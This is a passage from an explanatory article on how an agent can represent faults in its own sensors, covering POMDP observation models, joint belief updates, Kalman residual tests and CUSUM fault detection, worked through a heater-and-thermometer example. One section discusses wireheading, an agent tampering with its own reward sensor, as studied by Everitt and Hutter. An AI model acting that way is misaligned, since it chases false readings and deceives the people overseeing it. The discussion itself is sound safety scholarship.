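# How an agent can model the reliability of its own senses

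## Why an agent needs a model of its own senses

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People, warehouse robots and programs that control office heating are all agents. An agent gets its information about the present state of the world through its sensors, but sensors pick up noise, drift and break, and people sometimes tamper with them. The agent therefore has to work out both what the world is like and how far to trust its readings, using only those readings and its prior knowledge.

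The standard approach is to include the sensors in the agent's model of the world. The model gives the probability of each reading in each possible state of the world. A run of readings that is very improbable under any ordinary explanation is evidence that a sensor is faulty.

### A heater and a thermometer

Suppose a program controls an electric heater with the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C or above. Every 15 minutes it switches the heater on or off. Its only information about the room comes from a thermometer on the wall.

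The room's temperature is the *outcome*, meaning the actual state of the world or the part of it that the agent's goals concern. The thermometer's reading is the *observation*. The two usually agree so closely that people don't distinguish them, but they differ when sunlight falls on the thermometer, or when its battery runs down and the display freezes. Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, make the same distinction in a medical example, where a diabetic patient's actual blood sugar and measured blood sugar are separate variables.

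A program can run the heater without using the thermometer. If the program has the starting temperature, the heater's output and the rate at which the walls lose heat, it can calculate the temperature at any later time. Navigators call this dead reckoning. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains, in its section *Acting with Reasoning*, that small errors accumulate until the estimate is useless. In this example, one open window would be enough to make it useless. A purely reactive system, by contrast, maps each reading straight to an action and stores nothing. An ordinary thermostat is a reactive system, and it works well as long as its thermometer is working well.

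The textbook recommends combining prediction with sensing, which requires the agent to have a *world-model*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply this term to video generators, learned simulators and predictive models of physical dynamics, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The thermometer problem requires a narrower kind of model, one that assigns probabilities. This model has two main parts. The *transition model* gives the probability of the room's next state, given its present state and what the heater does. The *observation model*, which many authors call the sensor model, gives the probability of each thermometer reading, given the state of the room.

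### The model in symbols

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out its connections to artificial intelligence. A POMDP contains:

- a set of states *s*, the ways the world can be (here, the room is warm or cold, with 20 °C as the boundary);
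- a set of actions *a* (heater on, heater off);
- a set of observations *o* (the thermometer reads "warm" or reads "cold");
- the transition model, P(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next state;
- the observation model, P(o | s);
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores states and actions.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot determine the state from its sensors, either because several states produce the same stimulus or because the stimulus is misleading. Definitions differ on what the observation may depend on. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, it can depend on the action as well as the resulting state, which matters for a robot that has to point its camera. For a thermometer on a wall, P(o | s) is enough. The reward depends on the state of the room and the action, not on the number displayed.

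Some invented figures will make the example concrete. With the heater on, a cold room becomes warm within a quarter of an hour with probability 0.7, and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.9. The observation model is:

| | Reads "warm" | Reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Room is warm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Room is cold | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row sums to 1 because the thermometer must give some reading in any given state. This constraint doesn't apply to the columns, which do not sum to 1.

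Since the agent cannot see the state of the world, it keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares to show why the agent cannot act on the latest observation alone. The third square from the left is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts in one of those three, each equally likely. It tries to move east, an action that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Every observation has been the same, but the robot now has good reason to think it is in the fourth square. A properly computed belief state contains everything in the history of actions and observations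 that bears on where the robot is, so the robot can discard the history.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) bears on whether a capable agent needs a world-model or could get by on good habits. It proves, roughly, that if an agent comes close to the best possible performance on a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can recover the transition model from its choices alone. In the heater example, the outsider sets the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: of the next *n* times it switches the heater on in a cold room, at most *k* end with the room warm, or more than *k* do. The agent's first action must commit it to one of the two. As the outsider raises *k*, the agent changes its choice from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* is near *n* times the probability that the heater warms the room. The proof covers only fully observed environments, in which there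 is no gap between reading and state, so it leaves open whether a capable agent must also have a model of its senses. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to agents that randomise. The original theorem also shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent consults one when a reading looks odd.

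### From the reading back to the room

The observation model runs from the world to the sensor, in the direction of causation: a cold room causes the thermometer to read "cold". The agent needs to reason the other way. It has the reading and wants the probability that the room is cold, P(outcome | observation). The two quantities look alike and people often confuse them. Bayes' rule connects them:

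P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Here P(s) is the agent's belief before the reading arrived. The agent finds P(o), the total probability of that reading under the model, by adding up P(o | s) × P(s) over all states.

Suppose the agent has no idea whether the room is warm, so it gives each state probability 0.5, and it switches the heater on. Under the transition model, the probability that the room is warm 15 minutes later is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. The thermometer then reads "cold". The joint probability of a warm room and a "cold" reading was 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, and that of a cold room and a "cold" reading was 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. Their sum, 0.22, is P(o). The agent's new probability that the room is cold is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82.

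If it is August and the agent is 99% sure that the room is warm before looking at the thermometer, a "cold" reading from the same thermometer raises the probability of a cold room to only 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.15. In the earlier case, the same reading raised it to 0.82. P(reads "cold" | cold) is 0.90 in both cases because it describes the thermometer, but P(cold | reads "cold") changes because it also depends on everything else the agent knows. A designer can therefore specify a sensor once, by its observation model, and leave the agent to work out what each reading means.

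Bayes' rule in this form treats the reading as certain. The agent may doubt that the room is cold, but not that the reading was "cold". In *Imaginary Foundations*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) defends a related view of human perception. He argues that experience makes an agent certain of propositions in an extra, "imaginary" dimension of its space of possibilities.

### What it means for a reading to correlate with the world

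A good sensor's readings "correlate" with what it measures, meaning here that they are statistically dependent on it. That is, the probabilities of the readings differ from one state of the world to another. The ratio between the two entries in a reading's column of the table measures how much that reading should change the agent's belief. A "cold" reading is 18 times as probable in a cold room as in a warm one (0.90 against 0.05), so it is strong evidence that the room is cold. If the two entries were equal, the ratio would be 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the reading would not change the agent's belief. Readings can also be informative without matching the state of the world. A thermometer wired backwards, so that it nearly always read "warm" in a cold room, would be as informative as a good one to an agent that knew about the wiring.

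*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) covers the full range of how strongly an agent's observations can depend on the state of the world. At one extreme, the observation is the state itself, so the agent always knows the state. At the other, the agent gets the same observation in every state, as if it had no sensors. An office robot that checks for mail falls in between. In the mailroom, its sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. Anywhere else in the building, the sensor always reports "no mail". The strength of the dependence can therefore vary with the state, since a "no mail" report is good evidence that no mail is waiting only when the robot is in the mailroom, and elsewhere it provides no information about the mail.

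A sensor's reliability can also vary over time, as when a thermometer's battery is dying. An agent can model this by including the thermometer's condition in the state as a hidden variable. The condition can then change while the laws governing the process stay fixed, as the standard formalism requires. Zhu assumes that the observation mechanism stays the same for as long as the agent remains in one environment, and Russell and Norvig make the equivalent assumption that the process is stationary, meaning that its laws do not change.

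### An agent that takes readings for facts

Suppose a heater program has no observation model because its designer had it treat the thermometer's reading as the room's temperature. This is equivalent to a POMDP observation table with 1s where the reading and the temperature agree and 0s everywhere else. If the thermometer gets stuck on "cold", the program leaves the heater on and the room becomes stifling.

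More data cannot correct this program. Its model gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the room is warm and a broken thermometer is reading "cold". Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Because the program cannot represent a broken thermometer, it can explain the readings only by something in the room or the heater. If its model is rich enough, it may conclude that a window is open or that the heater has failed, and it may act on that conclusion.

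Allowing for a little noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent uses the table above, and the thermometer sticks on "cold" while the heater stays on. The agent's probability that the room is cold rises over the first few readings, then stays at about 0.87 for as long as the thermometer is stuck. Yet by the agent's transition model alone, a room heated for that long should be warm with a probability of about 0.87. The table gives every reading a small, independent chance of error, so the agent considers a hundred wrong readings in a row less likely than a room that keeps going cold.

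Russell and Norvig describe the same kind of failure in a battery-powered robot. Its battery meter reads 5, the maximum, twenty times in a row, then reads 0 because of a temporary fault. The robot's observation model allows for small errors but treats very large ones as extremely improbable. If a sudden loss of all charge is more probable than such an error, the robot concludes that its battery is probably empty, and a second 0 makes it almost certain. Presumably it then sends a distress signal and shuts down with a full battery. Russell and Norvig point out that drivers do better when the fuel light comes on in a sharp bend, because drivers know that fuel sloshing in the tank can throw off the gauge. They conclude that an observation model has to include the possibility of sensor failure if the system is to handle it properly. The essay *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* argues similarly that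 people who understand their own minds as flawed instruments can correct for the flaws.

If an agent's model includes sensor failure, the agent can notice when its perception has broken. For example, a long run of "cold" readings with the heater on is much more likely if the thermometer is stuck than if it works. The model also helps the agent pursue outcomes rather than readings. The agent can predict that a candle under the thermometer would produce a "warm" reading but leave the room cold, so if its goal concerns the room, it has no reason to use the candle. Such modelling is difficult because the agent must estimate its sensors' reliability without independent access to the world, some false surroundings would produce the same observations as real ones, and the sensor, the model and the agent are all physical parts of the world being modelled.

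## How a world-model can contain the agent's own sensors

A fixed observation table cannot represent a thermometer that has stuck. To represent one, a designer can start with a fixed observation model, make it depend on a hidden variable for the sensor's condition, and describe how that condition changes over time.

### Three steps from a fixed table to a sensor that breaks

The first step is to model the sensor as P(o | s), the probability of observation o given state s. The model has to contain probabilities, because an agent that knows only the maximum size of the error can't use most of the evidence. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, imagine an agent that knows only that its sensor is never off by more than 2 units. If its readings all fall between 2.8 and 3.1, it can conclude that the true value lies between 1.1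 and 4.8, and a thousand further readings of 3 would not narrow that range. If the model instead makes small errors more probable than large ones, each new reading near 3 strengthens the agent's belief that the true value is near 3.

The second step adds the *sensor status*, a hidden variable *h* for the condition of the sensor. The observation model becomes P(o | s, h). Suppose that the thermometer is either working or stuck on "warm", and that a working thermometer is right 95% of the time in either kind of room (slightly simpler figures than before):

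| | Reads "warm" | Reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Working, room warm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Working, room cold | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Stuck, room warm | 1 | 0 |
| Stuck, room cold | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because a stuck thermometer gives the same reading whatever the room is like. In effect, the agent has two observation tables and is unsure which one applies. A more realistic model would have more statuses, and some would have to include the temperature at which the display froze, if it can freeze at any temperature, or the size of the offset, if the thermometer drifts.

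The third step is to model how the status changes, using P(h′ | h, s, a), where h′ is the next status. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives a simple version for the robot with the faulty battery meter. Giving a false zero a reasonable probability in the observation table is enough for a meter that fails once and recovers, but if the meter fails permanently, the robot still ends up believing that its battery is empty. Lascarides therefore adds a variable for whether the meter is broken. A working meter has a very small probability of breaking at each step, and a broken one stays broken with probability 1 and reads 0 whatever the charge.

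The status can also depend on the world and on what the agent does, which is why *s* and *a* appear in the formula. Damp may corrode the thermometer's contacts, and the agent may be able to change the battery or knock the thermometer off the wall. When a model links a sensor's errors to conditions in the world, the errors carry information about those conditions. In *Exercise 15.19*, a textbook exercise on the same robot, brief faults in the battery meter become more likely as the outside temperature rises, and the question is whether the robot could infer the temperature from its battery readings. It could do so weakly, since erratic readings are some evidence of hot weather.

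### The joint belief update

The agent's belief state now covers pairs. It holds a probability b(s, h) for each combination of a state of the room and a status of the thermometer. After the agent takes action *a* and receives reading *o*, its new belief is

b′(s′, h′) = η × P(o | s′, h′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(h′ | h, s, a) × b(s, h)

where the sum runs over every earlier pair (s, h). The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

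- b(s, h) is the agent's belief before it acted.
- P(h′ | h, s, a) is the probability that the thermometer's status changes from h to h′.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model for the room. It leaves out h, on the assumption that a broken thermometer affects the room only through the agent's actions.
- P(o | s′, h′) is the probability of the reading, given the new room and the new status.
- η is 1 divided by the total probability of the reading, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

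The sum is a prediction, and predicting tends to spread out the agent's belief. Multiplying by the probability of the reading usually narrows it again. Bacchus and colleagues describe a robot on a line whose motor and position sensor are each exact half the time and otherwise off by one unit. At one point the robot assigns probability 0.62 to position 11 and splits the rest between positions 10 and 12. After it tries to move one unit forward and then one unit back, its belief covers the seven positions from 8 to 14, and the probability of position 11 has fallen to 0.33. A single sensor reading of 11 then eliminates all but three positions and raises the probability of 11 to 0.58.

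To find the probability that the thermometer is stuck, the agent sums b′(s′, stuck) over all states of the room. To find the probability that the room is warm, it sums b′(warm, h′) over all statuses of the thermometer. Both calculations require the probabilities of all pairs of room state and thermometer status, because a reading makes the two dependent even if they were independent beforehand.

### Three "warm" readings in an unheated room

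Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the thermometer is stuck on "warm". To test it, the agent leaves the heater off overnight, after which there is a 90% chance that the room is cold. In the morning the thermometer reads "warm".

A working thermometer gives that reading in two ways. The room may really be warm and the reading right, with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, or the room may be cold and the reading wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Together they make 0.14. A stuck thermometer reads "warm" with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the thermometer is stuck is now

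(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.14) = 0.01 / 0.1486

or about 6.7%. The agent repeats the test on two more days and gets the same reading each time. Each test multiplies the odds of "stuck" against "working" by 1 / 0.14, or about 7:

| | Before any test | After test 1 | After test 2 | After test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the thermometer is stuck | 1% | 6.7% | 34% | 79% |
| Probability that the room is warm that morning | 10% | 64% | 48% | 22% |

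The second row shows why the joint update matters. The reading is the same each morning, but it moves the agent's belief about the room less and less as the agent loses trust in the thermometer. An agent whose model had no stuck status would assign probability 0.68 to the room being warm every morning. If the probability that the thermometer is stuck reached 1, the agent would ignore the reading and return to 0.1, the probability it gets from the heater alone.

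The calculation assumes that the room's temperature on one day is independent of its temperature on the others. If the agent had taken all three readings in quick succession on one morning, the probability of "stuck" would have reached only about 11%, because a warm room that morning could explain all three. The calculation also assumes that the agent has the right figure for an unheated room. A neighbour's new boiler would produce the same readings, and the agent would need more evidence to distinguish such explanations from a broken sensor. The agent must also decide whether a 79% probability is high enough to act on.

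The example so far assumes that the thermometer's status never changes. Giving a working thermometer a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking each night hardly changes the percentages in the table, but it matters after a "cold" reading. A thermometer stuck on "warm" cannot give that reading, so the probability of "stuck" drops to zero. If the agent assumed a fixed status, the probability would stay at zero and the agent could never notice a later fault. Because the model includes the nightly chance of sticking, the probability is back at 0.1% the next morning and can rise again.

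### Measuring how much a reading tells the agent

Whereas the ratio between table entries rates a single reading, *mutual information* measures how much a sensor's readings tell the agent on average. For a room S and a reading O it is

I(S; O) = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × log₂ [P(o | s) / P(o)]

with the sum over all states and readings. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a question on which the odds were even.

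Suppose the agent thinks the room is equally likely to be warm or cold. With a working thermometer, each reading has an overall probability of 0.5. When the reading is right, which happens 95% of the time, the logarithm is log₂(0.95 / 0.5), or 0.93. When it is wrong, the logarithm is log₂(0.05 / 0.5), or −3.32. The average is 0.95 × 0.93 − 0.05 × 3.32, or about 0.71 bits. With a thermometer stuck on "warm", P("warm" | s) and P("warm") are both 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the reading carries 0 bits.

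An agent that is unsure whether its thermometer is stuck gets an intermediate amount of information from a reading. After the three tests, with the probability of "stuck" at 79%, another reading would provide only about 0.08 bits about a room with even odds of being cold. The amount also depends on how uncertain the agent already is about the room. The unheated room is probably cold, so removing all doubt about it would take 0.47 bits, of which a thermometer known to be working provides about 0.30.

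### Earlier formalisms

Researchers in logic, robotics, theoretical biology and AI safety have built models that contain the agent's sensors, and each field has added something that the formula P(o | s, h) does not specify.

Bacchus and colleagues work in the situation calculus, a logical language in which a "situation" is the whole history of actions up to some moment. They treat taking a reading as an action with two parameters, the value on the sensor and the true value, and the agent can choose neither. A function ℓ(a, s) gives the probability that action *a* occurs in situation *s*, rather than another action the agent could not tell apart from it. An example is the probability that the sensor shows 3.1 when the true position is 3.0. Because the function takes the whole situation as an argument, a designer can describe a sensor whose error depends on anything in the situation, including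 earlier readings, as happens with hysteresis.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong if the agent ignores the conditions under which it senses. A room may or may not contain a book, and its light may be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent's sensor can detect the book only if the light is on, and it does detect the book. The agent should now be certain that the light is on. If it conditions only on the book's being in the room, it will think the light is as likely to be off as on. It should instead condition on having *observed* the book, which is a stronger fact. The light plays the part of *h* here, and the joint update gives the right answer without special treatment.

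Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, also uses the situation calculus but treats sensors as passive, with no sensing actions. In this framework, opening one's eyes is an ordinary action that changes the world so that the eyes' output depends on what is in front of them. This is the more natural description of a wall thermometer that displays its reading all day.

Poole's robot has a sensor that detects whether the robot is in the same place as a key. Under Poole's two rules for the sensor, it fires when they are in the same place if the fact *sensor_true_pos* holds, and when they are in different places if *sensor_false_pos* holds. If these facts are drawn at random independently at each moment, the sensor's errors are independent, as in the fixed table. But the designer can also write rules for the facts themselves, in Poole's words "so that we can model how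 sensors break". He does not write out such a rule, but his rule for carrying the key can serve as a pattern: the robot still has the key if it had it before, did not put it down and did not accidentally drop it. In the same way, a display is stuck if it was stuck before and nobody has changed the battery, or if it has just become stuck. Poole's rules are deterministic, and all the uncertainty comes from the random facts that feed into them, so the designer can see exactly which chance events the model allows.

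*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) gives a more general treatment. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* to mean the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. To define it mathematically, Ay and Löhr describe the loop between agent and world with four Markov kernels, rules that assign a probability distribution over outputs to each input. The kernel α governs the world, φ the agent's internal state, π its actions and β its sensors. β(w; B) is the probability that the sensor reading falls in the set B when the world is in state *w*. This definition covers continuous readings as well as discrete ones, and it treats the sensor as a mechanism like the other three.

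The kernels also let us define which states of the world an agent can distinguish. Two states that give the same distribution of readings look alike at that moment, but the agent may still be able to tell them apart if some action would lead to different readings later. For example, suppose *w* includes the thermometer's condition, and the display is stuck. A warm room and a cold room then produce identical readings, and they always will if nothing can free the display. If the agent can change the battery, it can distinguish the two cases, because the repaired thermometer will probably read "warm" in one and "cold" in the other.

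All of these models leave the agent's interpretation of its readings in the background. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives it a place of its own. The name refers to Descartes's separation of mind and matter, since the framework assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment (an assumption that becomes awkward when the agent is itself a physical object). A Cartesian world model is a list of seven items, (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute):

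- E is the set of states the environment can be in.
- O is the set of observations the agent could receive.
- I is the set of internal states the agent could have.
- A is the set of actions available to the agent.
- *observe* gives the probability of each observation, given the state of the environment.
- *orient* gives the probability of each new internal state, given the observation and the previous internal state.
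- *execute* gives the probability of each new environmental state, given the old one and the action.

At each step, the environment is in a state *e* and the agent is in an internal state *i*. The agent chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to a state *e′* drawn from execute(e, a). The agent then receives an observation *o* drawn from observe(e′, a), and its internal state becomes *i′*, drawn from orient(o, i). The seven components do not include *decide*, the rule by which the agent picks an action from its internal state. Compared with a POMDP, the list omits the reward function and adds the internal states and *orient*.

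In the essay's example of an agent that sees through a video camera, *observe* describes what the camera would show in each state of the environment. *Observe* is therefore the same thing as the observation model, and a thermometer's status belongs in E, on the environment's side of the boundary. The framework adds a distinction between two kinds of failure. A frozen display affects what the agent receives, whereas a bug in the program that reads the display affects *orient*, though both can lead the agent to the same false belief. The essay also shows how to turn any POMDP into a Cartesian world model by using belief states as the internal states and the Bayesian update as *orient*. The joint update above is one such *orient*.

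None of these frameworks singles out tampering as a special case. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, start from it. Wireheading is their term for an agent's interfering with its own reward signal, as when a chess program alters its sensors to report a win after every game. In their model, a judge looks at the state of the world and issues an "inner" reward ř, which the agent never sees directly. The agent receives

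r = d_s(ř)

where d_s, the *self-delusion function*, describes what the sensor does to the signal in state *s*. If nothing has interfered with the sensor, d_s is the identity function, and the agent receives exactly what the judge sent. If the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1, d_s turns every input into 1. Everitt and Hutter split the state into two parts, s = (š, d_s), in which š is the condition of everything apart from the sensor. They define the function for rewards only, but the same construction works for any reading. A thermometer stuck on "warm" applies a constant function to the room's temperature, and one wired backwards applies an inverting function.

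Writing the status as a function shows how each kind of interference affects the evidence. If the function inverts the signal, an agent that knows this loses no information. A constant function destroys all the information in the signal. No function can add information, by a result in information theory called the data processing inequality, which Everitt and Hutter cite. Because d_s is part of the state that the agent's action brings about, the model can also represent an agent that breaks its own sensor on purpose.

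Everitt and Hutter doubt that a designer could usually specify B(r | s, ř), the probability of each received reward given the state and the inner reward, because the designer would have to know in which states the sensor has been altered. A hand-written model labels the sensor's status, but a neural network may represent the state as a long list of numbers with no obvious entry for it. Everitt and Hutter think an agent built around a correct version of this distribution would probably have no incentive to wirehead, but they propose a different method that doesn't need it.

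### What the larger model costs

Adding a sensor status multiplies the number of states. The heater program's two room states and two statuses make four pairs. Everitt and Hutter tested their ideas on a toy world with five inner states and four self-delusion functions, which make 20 pairs. Each further sensor multiplies the total again, so ten sensors with four possible statuses each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, for every state of the world. The work of calculating the joint update directly grows even faster, because the agent has to sum over all the earlier combinations for each new one.

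Keeping one list of probabilities for the room and another for the thermometer would save space, but the agent would lose information that it needs for interpreting later readings. After the first "warm" reading in the unheated room, the probability that the room is cold is 0.9 if the thermometer is stuck and 0.32 if it is working. Two separate lists cannot record that difference.

When many facts persist or fail independently, the number of rules in Poole's notation grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a description in probabilistic STRIPS, an older notation for actions with uncertain effects, grows exponentially. A compact description does not guarantee compact beliefs, but Poole points out that an agent need not maintain a belief state. It can instead follow a conditional plan, such as "if the sensor detects the key, pick it up; otherwise try the other room". The probabilities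 are needed to choose the plan, but the agent does not have to recalculate them as it acts.

These savings don't help with a fault that the designer left out. Greg Stanley and Associates, a consultancy, warns that Bayesian methods of diagnosis assume a complete model, so they will misdiagnose a missing fault as some other fault. Suppose the heater program's thermometer sticks on "cold", but the model's only statuses are "working" and "stuck on warm". A "cold" reading rules out "stuck on warm", so the program becomes certain that the stuck thermometer is working.

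The designer can add a catch-all status for unknown faults, under which either reading has probability 0.5 whatever the room's temperature. Suppose this status starts at 1%, and the program tests the thermometer on mornings when the heater has given the room a 0.9 probability of being warm. Each "cold" reading multiplies the odds of a fault by about 3.6, so the probability of a fault reaches 32% after three such readings and 85% after five. A specific "stuck on cold" status, also starting at 1%, would have reached 79% after three. The catch-all rises more slowly because it also assigns probability to "warm" readings, which a thermometer stuck on cold never gives. Even when the catch-all reaches 85%, the program cannot predict what the thermometer will read next.

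## How a mismatch between expectation and observation is detected

Besides running the joint update, an agent can check its model by comparing each reading with the one it predicted. It doesn't need a list of possible faults to do this. A large mismatch is evidence that something is wrong, though the cause may be the sensor, the room or the model.

### Surprise

The *surprise* of a reading is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability the agent assigned to the reading before receiving it. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits. On a morning after the heater has been off all night, a working thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.14, so a "warm" reading has a surprise of −log₂ 0.14, or 2.84 bits. A "cold" reading has probability 0.86 and a surprise of 0.218 bits.

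High surprise doesn't always mean that something is wrong. If a thermometer can display 1,000 values and the agent considers them all equally likely, every reading has a surprise of about 10 bits. The agent therefore has to compare the surprise it gets with the surprise it should expect, which is the average under its own model:

H = −Σ P(o) × log₂ P(o)

For the unheated room, H is 0.14 × 2.84 + 0.86 × 0.218, or 0.58 bits. The surprise of a "warm" reading is 2.84 bits, well above H, but one such reading is weak evidence of a fault because the model predicts one on about one morning in seven. After three in a row, the total surprise is 8.5 bits against an expected 1.75, and a working thermometer would produce that run only 0.3% of the time.

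Surprise that is too low can also indicate a fault. If the display has frozen on "cold", the agent registers 0.218 bits of surprise every morning. After 30 mornings the total is 6.5 bits, when the agent should have expected 17.5. A working thermometer would read "cold" 30 times in a row only about 1% of the time, so the run is good evidence of a fault, and a detector that checks only for high surprise would miss it.

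Some researchers use "surprise" for a different quantity. *CAVE* (2025), a study of anomalies in images, distinguishes information-theoretic surprise, the quantity above, from *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose the agent knows that its thermometer picks "warm" or "cold" at random. Each reading then has 1 bit of information-theoretic surprise but no Bayesian surprise, because it doesn't change what the agent believes about the room.

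### The squared residual of a Kalman filter

When a reading is a number such as 12 °C, the agent can measure a mismatch by the *residual*, the difference between the reading it received and the one it predicted. A residual of 8 °C is strong evidence of a problem if the prediction was precise and the sensor is accurate, and weak evidence otherwise.

The *Kalman filter* takes both into account. It is the Bayesian belief update for systems that change linearly and have Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, so a mean and a variance describe the agent's whole belief. Let P be the variance of the predicted temperature and R the variance of the sensor's noise. The residual ν then has variance S = P + R, and the test statistic is

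d = ν² / S

Engineers call ν the innovation and d the normalised innovation squared.

Suppose the heater has been off over a winter weekend. The program predicts that the room is at 4 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The thermometer reads 12 °C, so the residual is 8 °C. S is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, and d is 8² / 4.25, or 15.1.

If the filter's assumptions hold and it is well calibrated, d approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard Gaussian variable (*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, 2026). A variable with this distribution has a mean of 1 and exceeds 10.8 only 0.1% of the time. With 10.8 as the threshold, the program should treat the reading of 12 °C as suspect.

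The test is one way to compare surprise with expected surprise. With natural logarithms, the surprise of a Gaussian reading is d/2 plus a term that depends only on S, so it equals its expected value when d is 1.

Without the test, the filter would move its estimate almost all the way to the reading. Its *gain*, the fraction of the residual that it adds to its estimate, is P / S, or 0.94 here, so the estimate would jump from 4 °C to 11.5 °C.

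The result also depends on the program's estimate of its uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the prediction were 3 °C instead of 2 °C, d would be 6.9 and the reading would pass. An agent that is very unsure of the room's temperature can hardly detect a faulty thermometer. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* deals with this by suspending new fault declarations whenever the variance of the estimate is above a set limit.

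The agent can calculate d from only the readings and its own predictions. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts d with a similar statistic for the error in the estimate itself, which requires the true state and is therefore available only in simulation or with an external measuring system. However, d tests the sensor and the filter together, so a badly tuned filter can fail the test even if the thermometer is perfect.

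To detect persistent faults, the agent can average d over a window of readings. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) does this for a spacecraft's sensors in addition to testing single readings, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a moving average for each sensor to expose slow degradation. If a fault shifts every residual by 1.5 standard deviations, d exceeds 10.8 on only about 4% of single readings. But the expected total of d over ten readings is 32.5, which is above the 0.1% threshold of 29.6 for ten readings.

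Such averages fall when an agent discards suspect readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the d values of the remaining readings no longer follow the chi-square distribution. For example, if the agent discards the 5% of readings with d above 3.84, the average d of the rest is 0.76 even when everything works. A programmer who compared that average with 1 would wrongly conclude that the filter was overestimating its uncertainty, and might overlook a fault that raised the average from 0.76 to 1.

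### Adding up the evidence

The length of an averaging window is awkward to choose. A short one misses faint faults, and a long one dilutes a recent fault with older, healthy readings. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, avoids the choice by keeping a running total W. After each reading, the agent updates it:

W ← max(0, W + log [P₁(o) / P₀(o)])

Here P₀(o) is the probability of the reading if nothing has changed, and P₁(o) is its probability after the fault the agent is looking for. The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

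Take the catch-all fault, with its even odds of either reading. In the unheated room, a "warm" reading adds log₂(0.5 / 0.14), or 1.84 bits, and a "cold" reading subtracts 0.78. Suppose the thermometer fails after the fifth morning:

| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | cold | warm | cold | cold | cold | warm | warm | cold | warm | warm |
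| W (bits) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

With a threshold of 6 bits, the alarm goes off on the tenth morning. While the thermometer works, each reading lowers the sum by 0.42 bits on average. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, a sum without a floor would drift towards minus infinity before the change. After a year of good readings, it would be about 150 bits below zero, and a new fault would take most of another year to bring it back to zero. The floor at zero and the small nightly chance of sticking in the joint update both keep a long good record from hiding a new fault.

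CUSUM also estimates when the fault began. According to *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022), the starting point that gives the largest sum is the most likely time of the change. In the table this is just after the fifth morning, when W was last at zero.

### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In an example from *Ultimate limits*, a detector with a threshold of 6 responds quickly but often raises false alarms, while on the same data a threshold of 22 makes false alarms rare but the response slow. If readings are independent and the agent knows P₀ and P₁, no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) attributes this criterion to Lorden.

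*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives an approximation for the delay that becomes accurate when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ log γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

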